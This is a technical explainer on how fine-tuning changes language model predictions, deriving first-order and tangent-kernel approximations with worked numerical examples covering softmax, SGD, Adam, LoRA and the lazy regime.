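# First-order and kernel approximations of how fine-tuning changes language model predictions

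## What fine-tuning changes in a language model

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. During pretraining, developers train the model on a very large, general collection of documents. During fine-tuning, they use a much smaller set of chosen examples to make the model answer questions, follow instructions or keep to a required format. Both stages usually adjust the same parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. Because every prediction depends on these shared numbers, training on one example also changes predictions about others. A first-order approximation uses derivatives to estimate this change before the training takes place, and a kernel expresses it as a degree of similarity between the two examples.

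### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that may be whole words or fragments of them. The word "jumps" might become the two tokens "jump" and "s", to take an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

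$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the most probable token, "Sydney", is wrong.

Most answers run to more than one token. The model then assigns a probability to the first token given the prompt, to the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on, and the probability of the whole answer is the product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the answer's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, the log-probability of the answer is

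$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and they approach zero as the probability approaches one. Adding 0.1 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 1.105, whether the probability started at one half or one in a million. The log-probability of a long answer can therefore rise a lot while the answer remains very unlikely.

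### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use the prompt "Square this number. 2." with the answer "The result is 4." The model processes both parts as one sequence, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

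That loss is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, which compares the predicted probabilities $p$ with a target distribution $q$. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the standard target, which puts probability 1 on the token that occurs in the answer and 0 on every other token. With this target, the cross-entropy reduces to the negative log-probability of the correct token. Summed over the answer's tokens, the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. For "Canberra" in the example above, it is 1.41.

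Pretraining uses the same next-token loss as fine-tuning, usually over all the text. Fine-tuning differs mainly in starting from the pretrained weights and needing much less data. Xiao and Zhu say that fine-tuning typically uses tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, sometimes fewer, while pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens. Developers often try to keep the model near its starting point. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of the same name, describes masking the prompt out of the loss and, in some settings, adding either a little pretraining data or a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights.

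When the model trains on the Australian prompt with "Canberra" as the answer, the probability of "Canberra" rises. The combined probability of "Sydney" and "Melbourne" falls by the same amount, since the three sum to one. "Canberra" may well also become more likely after "The Australian parliament sits in", although the loss doesn't include that prompt. It may also become more likely after "The capital of New Zealand is", where it is wrong. These predictions change because the same parameters produce all of them.

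### The question and its uses

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use "learning dynamics" to mean how learning particular examples changes a model's predictions on others. The update example is the one the model trains on, and the observed example is the one whose prediction is measured. This section asks how much a training step on the update example changes the log-probability of the observed example, and whether that change can be calculated without doing the training.

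One can always measure how a single update changes a prediction by copying the model, training the copy on the update example and measuring the prediction again. This is easy for one example and one prediction, but 100,000 candidate examples require 100,000 updated copies. Measuring how a fully fine-tuned model would have behaved without one example takes even more computation, because each test repeats the whole of fine-tuning. Both effects are called influence, and they can disagree. An example may noticeably shift a prediction in one step yet make no difference when left out, if a dozen others in the data teach the same thing. Influence functions, which *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a way to estimate each training sample's impact on a test prediction, address the effect of leaving an example out. Ren (2025), in *Learning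 Dynamics of Deep Learning*, starts with the effect of a single step and builds up to the accumulated effect of many.

One reason to want such calculations is to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. If a model gives a false or objectionable answer, its developers would like to know which of many thousands of examples made that answer more likely. Predicting before training which examples will help with a given task would also help them choose data. Xiao and Zhu stress that the quality of a fine-tuned model often depends heavily on its examples, and that labelled examples are costly to produce.

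Side effects are perhaps the more pressing reason. Xiao and Zhu warn that extensive fine-tuning can make a model lose earlier knowledge, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Ren and Sutherland offer a hypothetical explanation for why a fine-tuned model might answer question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also begin to refuse harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's framework to this problem but tracks only the first token of each answer, because the full sequence complicates the analysis. The training loss can fall steadily without showing any of these effects.

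### Gradients and the first-order approximation

The gradient of a function of the model's parameters is a list of derivatives, one for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the function changes as that parameter increases and the rest stay put. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss $L$ and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

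The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small positive number that scales the step.

Gradients also serve for prediction. Let $f$ be any smooth function of the parameters, such as the log-probability of an observed answer, and let $\Delta\theta$ be the displacement that a training step produces. The first-order Taylor approximation replaces $f$ near the starting point by its value there plus its gradient times the displacement:

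$$f(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx f(\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(\theta) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

The dot denotes an inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Geometrically, the approximation replaces a curve with its tangent. For short steps, the error shrinks with the square of the step length, so halving the step reduces the error to about a quarter.

The Australian example shows both the use of this and its danger. Treat the logit of "Canberra" as the model's only parameter. The derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, here 0.755. Raising the logit by various amounts gives:

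| Increase in the logit | Predicted change in log-probability | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.649 |
| 3 | 2.266 | 1.265 |

The first prediction is nearly perfect, the second is tolerable, and the third is impossible because it implies a probability of about 2.4. Taylor's theorem guarantees accuracy for sufficiently small steps, but not that the steps in actual fine-tuning are small enough. Ren argues that the first-order term dominates over one step, or a short run of them, if the learning rate is relatively small, but grants that the neglected terms can matter over longer training. How long the approximation stays accurate in a real training run is a question for experiment and for the theory of the "lazy" regime, in which the gradients hardly change during training.

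### How the optimiser and LoRA alter the step

Computing the gradient over an entire dataset for every step would be far too slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch, or even a single example. Each step changes the parameters by minus the learning rate times the gradient on that batch. This makes SGD the easiest optimiser to analyse, because if the batch is one update example, the direction of the step depends on that example alone.

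Most language models, however, train with Adam or a close relative. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced a method that adapts the step to the recent history of the gradients. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient, $m$, and one of its square, $v$. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, it then moves the parameter by

$$-\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

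where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each parameter thereby gets what *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) calls an effective step size of its own. Take two parameters whose gradients stay steady at 1 and 0.01. SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second. Adam moves both by roughly $\eta$, because dividing by the root of the average square cancels the difference in scale.

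With Adam, the displacement no longer points along the gradient of the update example, and it depends partly on earlier examples, whose gradients remain in Adam's averages. The Taylor approximation still applies, since it works for any small displacement, but a formula that assumes an SGD step does not automatically describe an Adam step. Ren's derivation assumes SGD and leaves the momentum in Adam as a possible extension. The Command A team fine-tuned with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

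A further change concerns which parameters move at all. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the pretrained weights and train a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large matrices, and for a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

in which $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and it is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 4 adjusts 98,304. (The method also multiplies $BA$ by a fixed scaling factor.) Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the product is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

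LoRA was originally meant to reduce the memory and storage that fine-tuning requires. On GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank-4 additions to only two kinds of matrix in each layer, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On the benchmarks they tried, the results matched or beat those of full fine-tuning. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports exponential growth in the number of papers about the method. However, a low rank does not by itself guarantee that the model's predictions stay close to where they began, because a rank-1 matrix can have arbitrarily large entries and the first-order approximation depends on the size of the displacement as well as its direction.

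### Kernels as measures of similarity

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns the inner product of their features, where an input's features are a list of numbers that describes it. For example, if the inputs are pairs of numbers, the features of $(a, b)$ could be $a^2$, $\sqrt{2}\,ab$ and $b^2$. For the inputs $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$, the products of matching features are 9, 12 and 4, so the kernel is their sum, 25. Squaring the inner product of the original pairs, which is 5, gives the same result without computing any features. This shortcut makes kernels practical when the list of features is very long. In general, a kernel's value is large and positive when the two lists of features point the same way as vectors, zero when they are orthogonal, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

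How a kernel measures similarity depends on the choice of features. For a neural network, one natural choice is the gradients of its outputs, which describe how changing each parameter would alter the prediction on a given input. The kernel built from these gradients is called the tangent kernel. Under this kernel, two inputs are similar if the same changes to the parameters would move their outputs in similar ways, which need not match a human reader's sense of similarity.

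In a small experiment by Ren with a classifier of handwritten digits, training on one image affected a similar-looking image more than a dissimilar one. Ren trained the network for one step on an image of a 4, using a large learning rate to make the effects visible. The probability of the label "4" went up for that image, as it should, and almost nothing changed for an image of a 0. The step also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, which looks rather like a 4, even though "4" is the wrong label for it.

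## How one training step changes the probability of another answer

A single training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability that Ren's digit network would label a 9 as "4". Ren and Sutherland adapt a formula for the size of such side effects from earlier work on classifiers. The formula follows from just the first-order approximation, the SGD update and the chain rule.

### Deriving the formula

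Let the update example be a prompt $x_u$ with a one-token answer $y_u$, and let $x_o$ be the observed prompt. The model has $d$ parameters and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. For any prompt $x$, write $z(x)$ for the column of $V$ logits and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ for the column of $V$ probabilities. The first-order approximation applies to all $V$ log-probabilities at once:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx \nabla_\theta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o)\, \Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta\theta = -\eta\, \nabla_\theta L(x_u, y_u)$$

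Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o)$ is a matrix with $V$ rows and $d$ columns, one gradient per row. The parameters affect the log-probabilities only through the logits, so the chain rule splits this matrix in two:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = A(x_o)\, J(x_o)$$

The matrix $J(x) = \nabla_\theta z(x)$ holds the gradients of the logits, and $A$ holds the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the logits. The softmax determines $A$. Since $\log \pi_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, a small increase in a token's own logit raises its log-probability at the rate $1 - \pi_i$, while an increase in another logit $z_j$ lowers it at the rate $\pi_j$. In matrix form, with $I$ for the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones,

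$$A(x_o) = I - \mathbf{1}\,\pi(\cdot \mid x_o)^\top$$

The loss on the update example also depends on the parameters only through the logits, so its gradient, written as a column, is $J(x_u)^\top G(x_u, y_u)$. The vector $G$ is the residual, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy it is

$$G(x_u, y_u) = \pi(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_{y_u}$$

where $e_{y_u}$ has a 1 in the position of the correct token and 0 everywhere else. Putting the pieces together gives the one-step formula:

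$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u), \qquad K(x_o, x_u) = J(x_o)\, J(x_u)^\top$$

Ren and Sutherland estimate that the neglected remainder is of order $\eta^2 \lVert J(x_u) \rVert_{\text{op}}^2$, where the operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The residual's length never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, so it can't make this term arbitrarily large. Ren argues that the logit gradients also stay bounded as long as training doesn't diverge, particularly since practitioners commonly clip large gradients. But the order notation omits a constant that depends on how sharply the log-probabilities curve as the parameters change, and in a strongly curved region even a modest learning rate can produce a large error.

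All three factors take their values at the current parameters. The formula for one step therefore holds whether or not the kernel later changes.

### What the residual, the kernel and the centring matrix do

The residual sets how strongly the step pushes each logit, and in which direction. In the Australian example, training on "Canberra" gives a residual of 0.665 for "Sydney", −0.755 for "Canberra" and 0.090 for "Melbourne". Because of the minus sign in the formula, the step pushes the logit of "Canberra" up and the other two down. Most of the downward push is on "Sydney", the wrong answer that the model currently favours. The entries of the residual always sum to zero, and they all shrink towards zero as the probability of "Canberra" approaches one, so training on an answer that the model has already learned has almost no effect on its other predictions.

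The kernel $K$ determines how this push changes the logits on the observed prompt. It is a $V \times V$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the gradient of logit $i$ on the observed prompt and the gradient of logit $j$ on the update prompt. $K$ is the empirical kernel, which depends on the parameters of the actual network. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 to analyse infinitely wide networks.

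A training step that pushes one token's logit up or down can change other tokens' logits too. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) splits a classifier's kernel into a diagonal part and a non-diagonal part, which involves the tangent kernel of the layers that compute the features. Through the diagonal part, a push on one token's logit changes only that logit. When training also adjusts the features, a push on "Canberra" can also change the logits of tokens with similar output weights.

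Ren uses the kernel's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to measure the overall strength of the link between two examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the kernel for a single pair of prompts has 2.5 billion entries, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses an approximation to avoid running out of GPU memory.

The matrix $A$ turns changes in the logits into changes in the log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change from each logit's change, weighting the average by the model's current probabilities on the observed prompt. If a step raised every logit by 0.1, the average would also be 0.1 and the log-probabilities would not change. This matches the softmax, which stays the same when the same number is added to every logit. A token that already has most of the probability gains little from an increase in its own logit, because most of that increase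 is subtracted with the average.

### From three factors to one inner product

Often only one observed answer matters. To get the change for the token $y_o$, take the corresponding row of the formula. That row of $A$ is $(e_{y_o} - \pi(\cdot \mid x_o))^\top$, and multiplying it by $J(x_o)$ gives the gradient of the answer's log-probability. On the other side, $-G$ equals $e_{y_u} - \pi(\cdot \mid x_u)$, and multiplying it by $J(x_u)^\top$ gives the same kind of gradient for the trained answer. With

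$$g_o = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_o \mid x_o), \qquad g_u = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_u \mid x_u)$$

the formula reduces to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o \mid x_o) \approx \eta\; g_o \cdot g_u$$

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves the decomposition for a single answer token, where the left-hand side is a number. This form requires no $V \times V$ matrix, only two gradients with one entry per parameter, each computed by backpropagation, as in training.

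Each parameter contributes the product of two slopes to the inner product, one for each log-probability. The contribution is positive if moving the parameter changes both log-probabilities in the same direction, and negative if it changes them in opposite directions. The predicted change depends on the sum of these contributions over all the parameters that training adjusts, so LoRA and full fine-tuning can give different values for the same two examples.

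### A model with three tokens

A very small model illustrates the formula and shows where it is inaccurate. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the logits are linear in fixed features, $z(x) = W\varphi(x)$, where training changes only the matrix $W$. The kernel is then the identity matrix multiplied by the inner product of the two prompts' features. Suppose this inner product is 0.5, and the model starts with probability 1/3 for every token on both prompts and is trained for one step on token 1.

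The residual is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). Multiplying it by 0.5 and by $-\eta$ gives logit changes on the observed prompt of $\eta/3$ for token 1 and $-\eta/6$ for each of the others. These changes average to zero under uniform probabilities, so $A$ leaves them unchanged and they are also the predicted changes in log-probability. Adding them to the logits and reapplying the softmax gives the exact changes in log-probability.

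| Learning rate | Token | Predicted change in log-probability | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | +0.100 | +0.0975 |
| 0.3 | 2 and 3 | −0.050 | −0.0525 |
| 3 | 1 | +1.0 | +0.730 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.770 |

The error is about 0.0025 for every token at the smaller learning rate and 0.27 at the larger one. Making the step ten times as long increased the error about a hundredfold, as expected if the error grows with the square of the step length.

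This error comes entirely from the softmax term $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which the formula replaces with its tangent. The logits are exactly linear in $W$, so they contribute no error. The softmax term is the same for all three tokens, so their log-probabilities have the same error. At a learning rate of 3, the predicted log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of 0.906, 0.202 and 0.202, which sum to 1.31. The true probabilities are 0.691, 0.154 and 0.154.

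Linearising the logits and linearising the log-probabilities are therefore different approximations. Linearising the logits and then applying the softmax always gives a proper probability distribution, and in this model the result is exact. Linearising the log-probabilities gives the simple inner product but adds a further error. In a deep network the logits are also nonlinear in the parameters, so both approximations have errors, but only the linearised log-probabilities can imply probabilities that sum to more than one.

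The softmax error also has a constant sign. When the logits are linear, the exact change in log-probability is never higher than the predicted one, because $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ is convex and lies above its tangents. A large step may therefore make an answer less likely even if its inner product is slightly positive.

### Answers with many tokens

If the training answer is "Canberra, not Sydney", the model learns to predict the token after "not" from the prompt followed by "Canberra, not", even if it would have begun its own answer with "Sydney". Supplying the correct earlier tokens is called teacher forcing. A causal mask limits each prediction to the tokens before it, so the model can process the whole answer in one pass.

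Each position thus becomes a prediction problem of its own, with the prompt and the answer so far as its input. Ren and Sutherland use this to carry the decomposition over to sequences. If the trained answer has $L$ tokens, the change at position $m$ of the observed answer is

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o, y_{o,<m}) \approx -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_m\, K_{m,l}\, G_l$$

There is a separate kernel matrix $K_{m,l}$ for every pair of positions. An observed answer of 30 tokens and a trained answer of 20 give 600 of these matrices. The inner product is far more economical. The log-probability of the observed answer is the sum over its $M$ tokens, so its gradient is the sum of theirs, and with $g_{o,m}$ and $g_{u,l}$ for the gradients of single tokens,

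$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o \mid x_o) \approx \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{l=1}^{L} g_{o,m} \cdot g_{u,l} = \eta\; g_o \cdot g_u$$

The result has the same form as before, with whole answers in place of single tokens. (If the training code averages the loss over the answer's tokens instead of summing it, the right-hand side needs dividing by $L$. For a batch of several examples whose losses the code averages, the predicted change is the average of their separate effects.)

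For whole answers, the kernel depends on the answers as well as the prompts, because the input at each position includes the earlier answer tokens. This lets Ren and Sutherland analyze how learning one response to a prompt changes the probability of another response to the same prompt, which they also measure in Pythia and Qwen models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracks only the first answer token, whose only input is the prompt, so its kernel does not depend on the answers.

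An answer's total log-probability can rise even when a crucial token becomes much less likely. Suppose that a step raises the log-probability of 99 routine words in an observed answer by 0.01 each and lowers that of the one crucial name by 0.5. The total still rises by 0.49. The formula also concerns the probability of an answer fixed in advance. It doesn't directly give the answer that the model will write when it generates its own text, because a change to an early token alters the input for everything after it.

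### The sign and size of the inner product

The step should make the observed answer more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ren describes a study of image classifiers that sorts pairs of training examples in a similar way. In an interchangeable pair, the model learns much the same thing from either example, so keeping one is enough. The examples in an orthogonal pair hardly affect each other. In a contradictory pair, learning either example reduces the model's confidence in the other.

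Whether two examples contradict each other isn't always obvious from their content. For a model with fixed features, the inner product is

$$g_o \cdot g_u = \big(\varphi(x_o) \cdot \varphi(x_u)\big)\,\big(e_{y_o} - \pi(\cdot \mid x_o)\big) \cdot \big(e_{y_u} - \pi(\cdot \mid x_u)\big)$$

Suppose that a model's vocabulary is "Canberra", "Wellington" and "Sydney", and that it gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 after both "The capital of Australia is" and "The capital of New Zealand is". Suppose also that the features of the two prompts have an inner product of 0.5, and that we train the model for one step on "Canberra" for Australia with a learning rate of 0.1. On the New Zealand prompt, the predicted log-probability of "Canberra" rises by 0.086, which is an unwanted side effect. The predicted log-probability of "Wellington" also rises, by 0.036, even though the training answer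 was "Canberra". This happens because "Sydney" was the most probable answer to both prompts, and lowering its probability leaves more for the other answers.

The size of the inner product depends on three quantities, the lengths of the two gradients and the cosine of the angle between them:

$$g_o \cdot g_u = \lVert g_o \rVert\, \lVert g_u \rVert \cos\alpha$$

Suppose the gradient for the observed answer has length 1, and there are two candidate training examples. The first has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the observed gradient, so the dot product is 1.0. The second has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, so the dot product is 0.8. Under SGD, the first example raises the probability of the observed answer more, even though its cosine is much lower. The dot product predicts the effect of an ordinary SGD step, while the cosine predicts which example would help more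 if every step had the same length. Gradients tend to be long when the model assigns the training answer a low probability, so ranking by dot product can favour surprising examples, including mislabelled ones.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference between size and direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes both images and text, to solve jigsaw puzzles, and measured what it forgot. One test was RefCOCO, in which the model must find an object in a picture from a description. The model's accuracy was 88.8% before fine-tuning. Training on the puzzle answers alone reduced it to 6.1%, and training on answers with reasoning written by GPT-4o reduced it to 74.2%. Training on correct solutions written by a copy of the model that had already learned the puzzles through reinforcement learning reduced it only to 84.6%.

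Computing the kernel's norm directly took too much computation, so to estimate how strongly each training set interfered with the old task, they measured the actual change in log-probability and divided it by the sizes of $A$ and $G$. Up to the learning rate and higher-order terms, this gives a lower bound on the norm. A large value implies a large kernel, but a small value may only mean that the push and the kernel were poorly aligned. The bare answers had by far the highest estimates, consistent with the severe forgetting. For this model, however, the GPT-4o reasoning generally had lower estimates than the model's own solutions but caused more forgetting. A norm has no sign, so it can't show whether a strong link between two examples helps or harms.

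### The symmetry between update and observed example

The inner product doesn't depend on the order of the two gradients. So, to first order, an SGD step on the update answer changes the observed answer's log-probability by the same amount as a step on the observed answer would change the update answer's. This holds when both steps start from the same parameters and use the same learning rate. Zhang and colleagues state this as a theorem, with an error of order $\eta^2$.

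The first-order prediction is the same in both directions, even when one example is much better learned than the other. Suppose the three-token model has a feature inner product of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.3, and probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the observed prompt. Training token 1 on the update prompt, where it has probability 1/3, raises its logit on the observed prompt by 0.1. The centring matrix then subtracts 0.07, leaving a predicted log-probability change of 0.03. In the reverse direction, the residual is small because token 1 already has probability 0.8, so its logit on the update prompt rises by only 0.03. Centring subtracts nothing here, so the predicted change is again 0.03. The exact changes are 0.0283 and 0.0298, which differ slightly because of higher-order terms.

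The symmetry does not hold for changes in probability, because the same rise in log-probability adds more to a larger probability. A rise of 0.03 in log-probability adds about 0.024 to a probability of 0.8 but only about 0.010 to a probability of 1/3.

Ren reports that the mutual influence between classes of handwritten digits is "not strictly symmetric", and attributes this to differences in $A$ and $G$. This is compatible with the theorem, which compares the same two answers in both directions. Suppose one experiment trains on an image of a 4 with the label "4" and measures the effect on the label "4" for an image of a 9. The matching reverse experiment trains on the image of the 9 with the label "4" and measures the effect on "4" for the image of the 4. Training on the 9 with its own label "9" and measuring the effect on "9" for the other image uses a different pair of gradients, so the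 result need not match that of the first experiment.

Zhang and colleagues use the symmetry to explain why training on the model's own solutions caused less forgetting. These solutions had low perplexity under the original model, meaning that it already assigned them fairly high probability. The researchers infer that pretraining on the old knowledge had made such solutions more likely, and conclude that training on the solutions should support the old knowledge. This inference is less rigorous than the theorem because it also requires the kernel to have stayed roughly the same over the many earlier parameter values of pretraining, which they assume. Low perplexity could also come from pretraining text unrelated to the old tasks. Their more direct evidence is that the perplexity of text representing the old knowledge fell or stayed low during training on the model's own solutions but rose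 during training on the GPT-4o reasoning.

*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024), which is partly about whether models can draw logical inferences, treats symmetry as the tangent kernel's most relevant constraint. Many inferences run only one way. Learning that Rex is a poodle should make a model confident that Rex is a dog, while learning that Rex is a dog should raise its confidence in "poodle" much less. But in a single small SGD step, training on "poodle" must raise the log-probability of "dog" by nearly as much as training on "dog" raises the log-probability of "poodle". The gains in probability can still differ if "dog" starts out much more likely than "poodle".

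The symmetry holds for SGD but not for gradient training in general. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about $\eta$, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient entry, so the predicted change in the observed answer's log-probability is $\eta$ times the inner product of the observed gradient with the signs of the update gradient. For example, if a model has two parameters, an observed gradient of (1, 2) and an update gradient of (3, −1), the inner product of the gradients is 1, and SGD predicts a change of $+\eta$ whichever example it trains on. With Adam, training on the update example lowers the observed answer's log-probability by $\eta$, while training on the observed example raises the update answer's by $2\eta$.

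## Many steps, a fixed kernel and the lazy regime

A fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each step starts from parameters that the earlier ones have already moved. The one-step formula still holds if we recompute its factors every time. Write $f_s(x)$ for the model's outputs (its logits) on input $x$ after $s$ steps. If step $s$ trains on the example $x_s$, the total change over $T$ steps of SGD is approximately

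$$f_T(x) - f_0(x) \approx -\eta \sum_{s=0}^{T-1} K_s(x, x_s)\, G_s$$

where $K_s$ and $G_s$ are the kernel and the residual just before that step. This sum can explain a run afterwards, but it can't predict one, because finding the later kernels requires doing the training. If the kernel stayed as it was at the start, only the residuals would change, and they depend only on outputs that the formula itself supplies. One could then calculate the whole run from the pretrained model.

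*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions for this "kernel behavior". At each step, the change in the output must be close to the current gradient times the parameter displacement. The gradient must also stay close to its value before training. Small steps guarantee only the first condition. With a tiny learning rate, the output may change almost linearly at every step, but after ten thousand steps the gradients may point in a very different direction.

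### The linearised model and its closed-form solution

The linearised model satisfies both conditions by construction. It replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x; \theta) = f_0(x) + J_0(x)\,(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $J_0(x)$ holds the gradients of the outputs at $\theta_0$. The model is linear in its parameters but not in its input, since $J_0(x)$ comes from the full network and can be a very complicated function of $x$. Its gradients do not change as the parameters change, so its kernel is constant. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) shows the converse, that a model whose tangent kernel is constant throughout parameter space must be linear in its parameters.

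For squared loss, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the result of training in closed form. Let $X$ be all the training inputs, $Y$ their targets and $K = K(X,X)$ the kernel between every pair of training inputs. The residual of the loss $\tfrac12 \lVert f(X) - Y \rVert^2$ is just $f(X) - Y$. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the training outputs follow

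$$\frac{d}{dt} f_t(X) = -\eta K\,\big(f_t(X) - Y\big)$$

The gap to the targets shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so it decays exponentially, as $e^{-\eta t K}(f_0(X) - Y)$. The output on any other input $x$ moves at the rate $-\eta K(x,X)(f_t(X) - Y)$. Putting in the decaying gap and integrating over time gives

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta t K(X,X)}\right)\big(Y - f_0(X)\big)$$

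provided that $K(X,X)$ has an inverse. For ordinary gradient descent with $i$ steps, $(I - \eta K)^i$ takes the place of the exponential. After long training the exponential vanishes, and what remains is kernel regression: the change at $x$ is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs.

Because of the inverse, near-duplicate training examples add little to each other's effect on the final prediction. Suppose a model with a single output trains on two such examples. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself, 0.9 with the other and 0.8 with an observed example, and both outputs start 1 below their targets. In the first step, each training example raises the observed output by $0.8\eta$, as much as it would on its own. By the end of training, the pair has raised it by 0.84, while either example alone would have raised it by 0.80. Leaving one out therefore changes the final prediction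 by only 0.04, although both had a large one-step influence.

The exponential determines what the model learns first, because the part of the gap along each eigenvector of $K$ shrinks at a rate of $\eta$ times the eigenvalue. For the near-duplicates, the eigenvalue is 1.9 for the part the two gaps share and 0.1 for the difference between them. Suppose one output is too low by 1 and the other is already right. At $\eta t = 2$ the low output has risen by 0.58, but the correct one has also risen, by 0.40. Training slowly undoes this error, and about 0.05 of it remains at $\eta t = 23$. Side effects can therefore appear and then fade during a run even if the kernel never changes.

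### What changes for cross-entropy

Language models train on cross-entropy, and for this loss the linearised model follows

$$\frac{d}{dt} f_t(x) = -\eta\, K(x,X)\,\big(\pi_t(X) - Q\big)$$

where $\pi_t(X)$ are the predicted probabilities on the training inputs and $Q$ the target distributions. The kernel is as constant as before. But the softmax makes the residual a nonlinear function of the logits, and the equation no longer has a general closed-form solution. One has to solve it numerically, which still requires only the kernel and the initial outputs.

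The run also has no natural stopping point if the target puts probability 1 on the correct token, because raising that token's logit always lowers the loss. Consider one training example with two possible answers, and let $f$ be the correct answer's logit minus the other's, starting at 0. With a fixed kernel value $k$ for this difference, the solution satisfies $f + e^f = 1 + \eta k t$. So $f$ is 2.2 when $\eta k t = 10$, 4.6 when it is 100 and 6.9 when it is 1,000. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to $f$, without limit, so a linearisation around the starting point cannot stay accurate indefinitely.

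Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved this observation for fully connected networks and a simplified form of residual network. Under cross-entropy, the tangent kernel of a network of any finite width does not stay close to its infinite-width value if training continues forever. The order of the limits matters, because in other work that fixes the training time before widening the network, the kernel stays closer to that value. Fine-tuning usually stops long before the logits grow very large, so the theorem matters mainly for overtraining.

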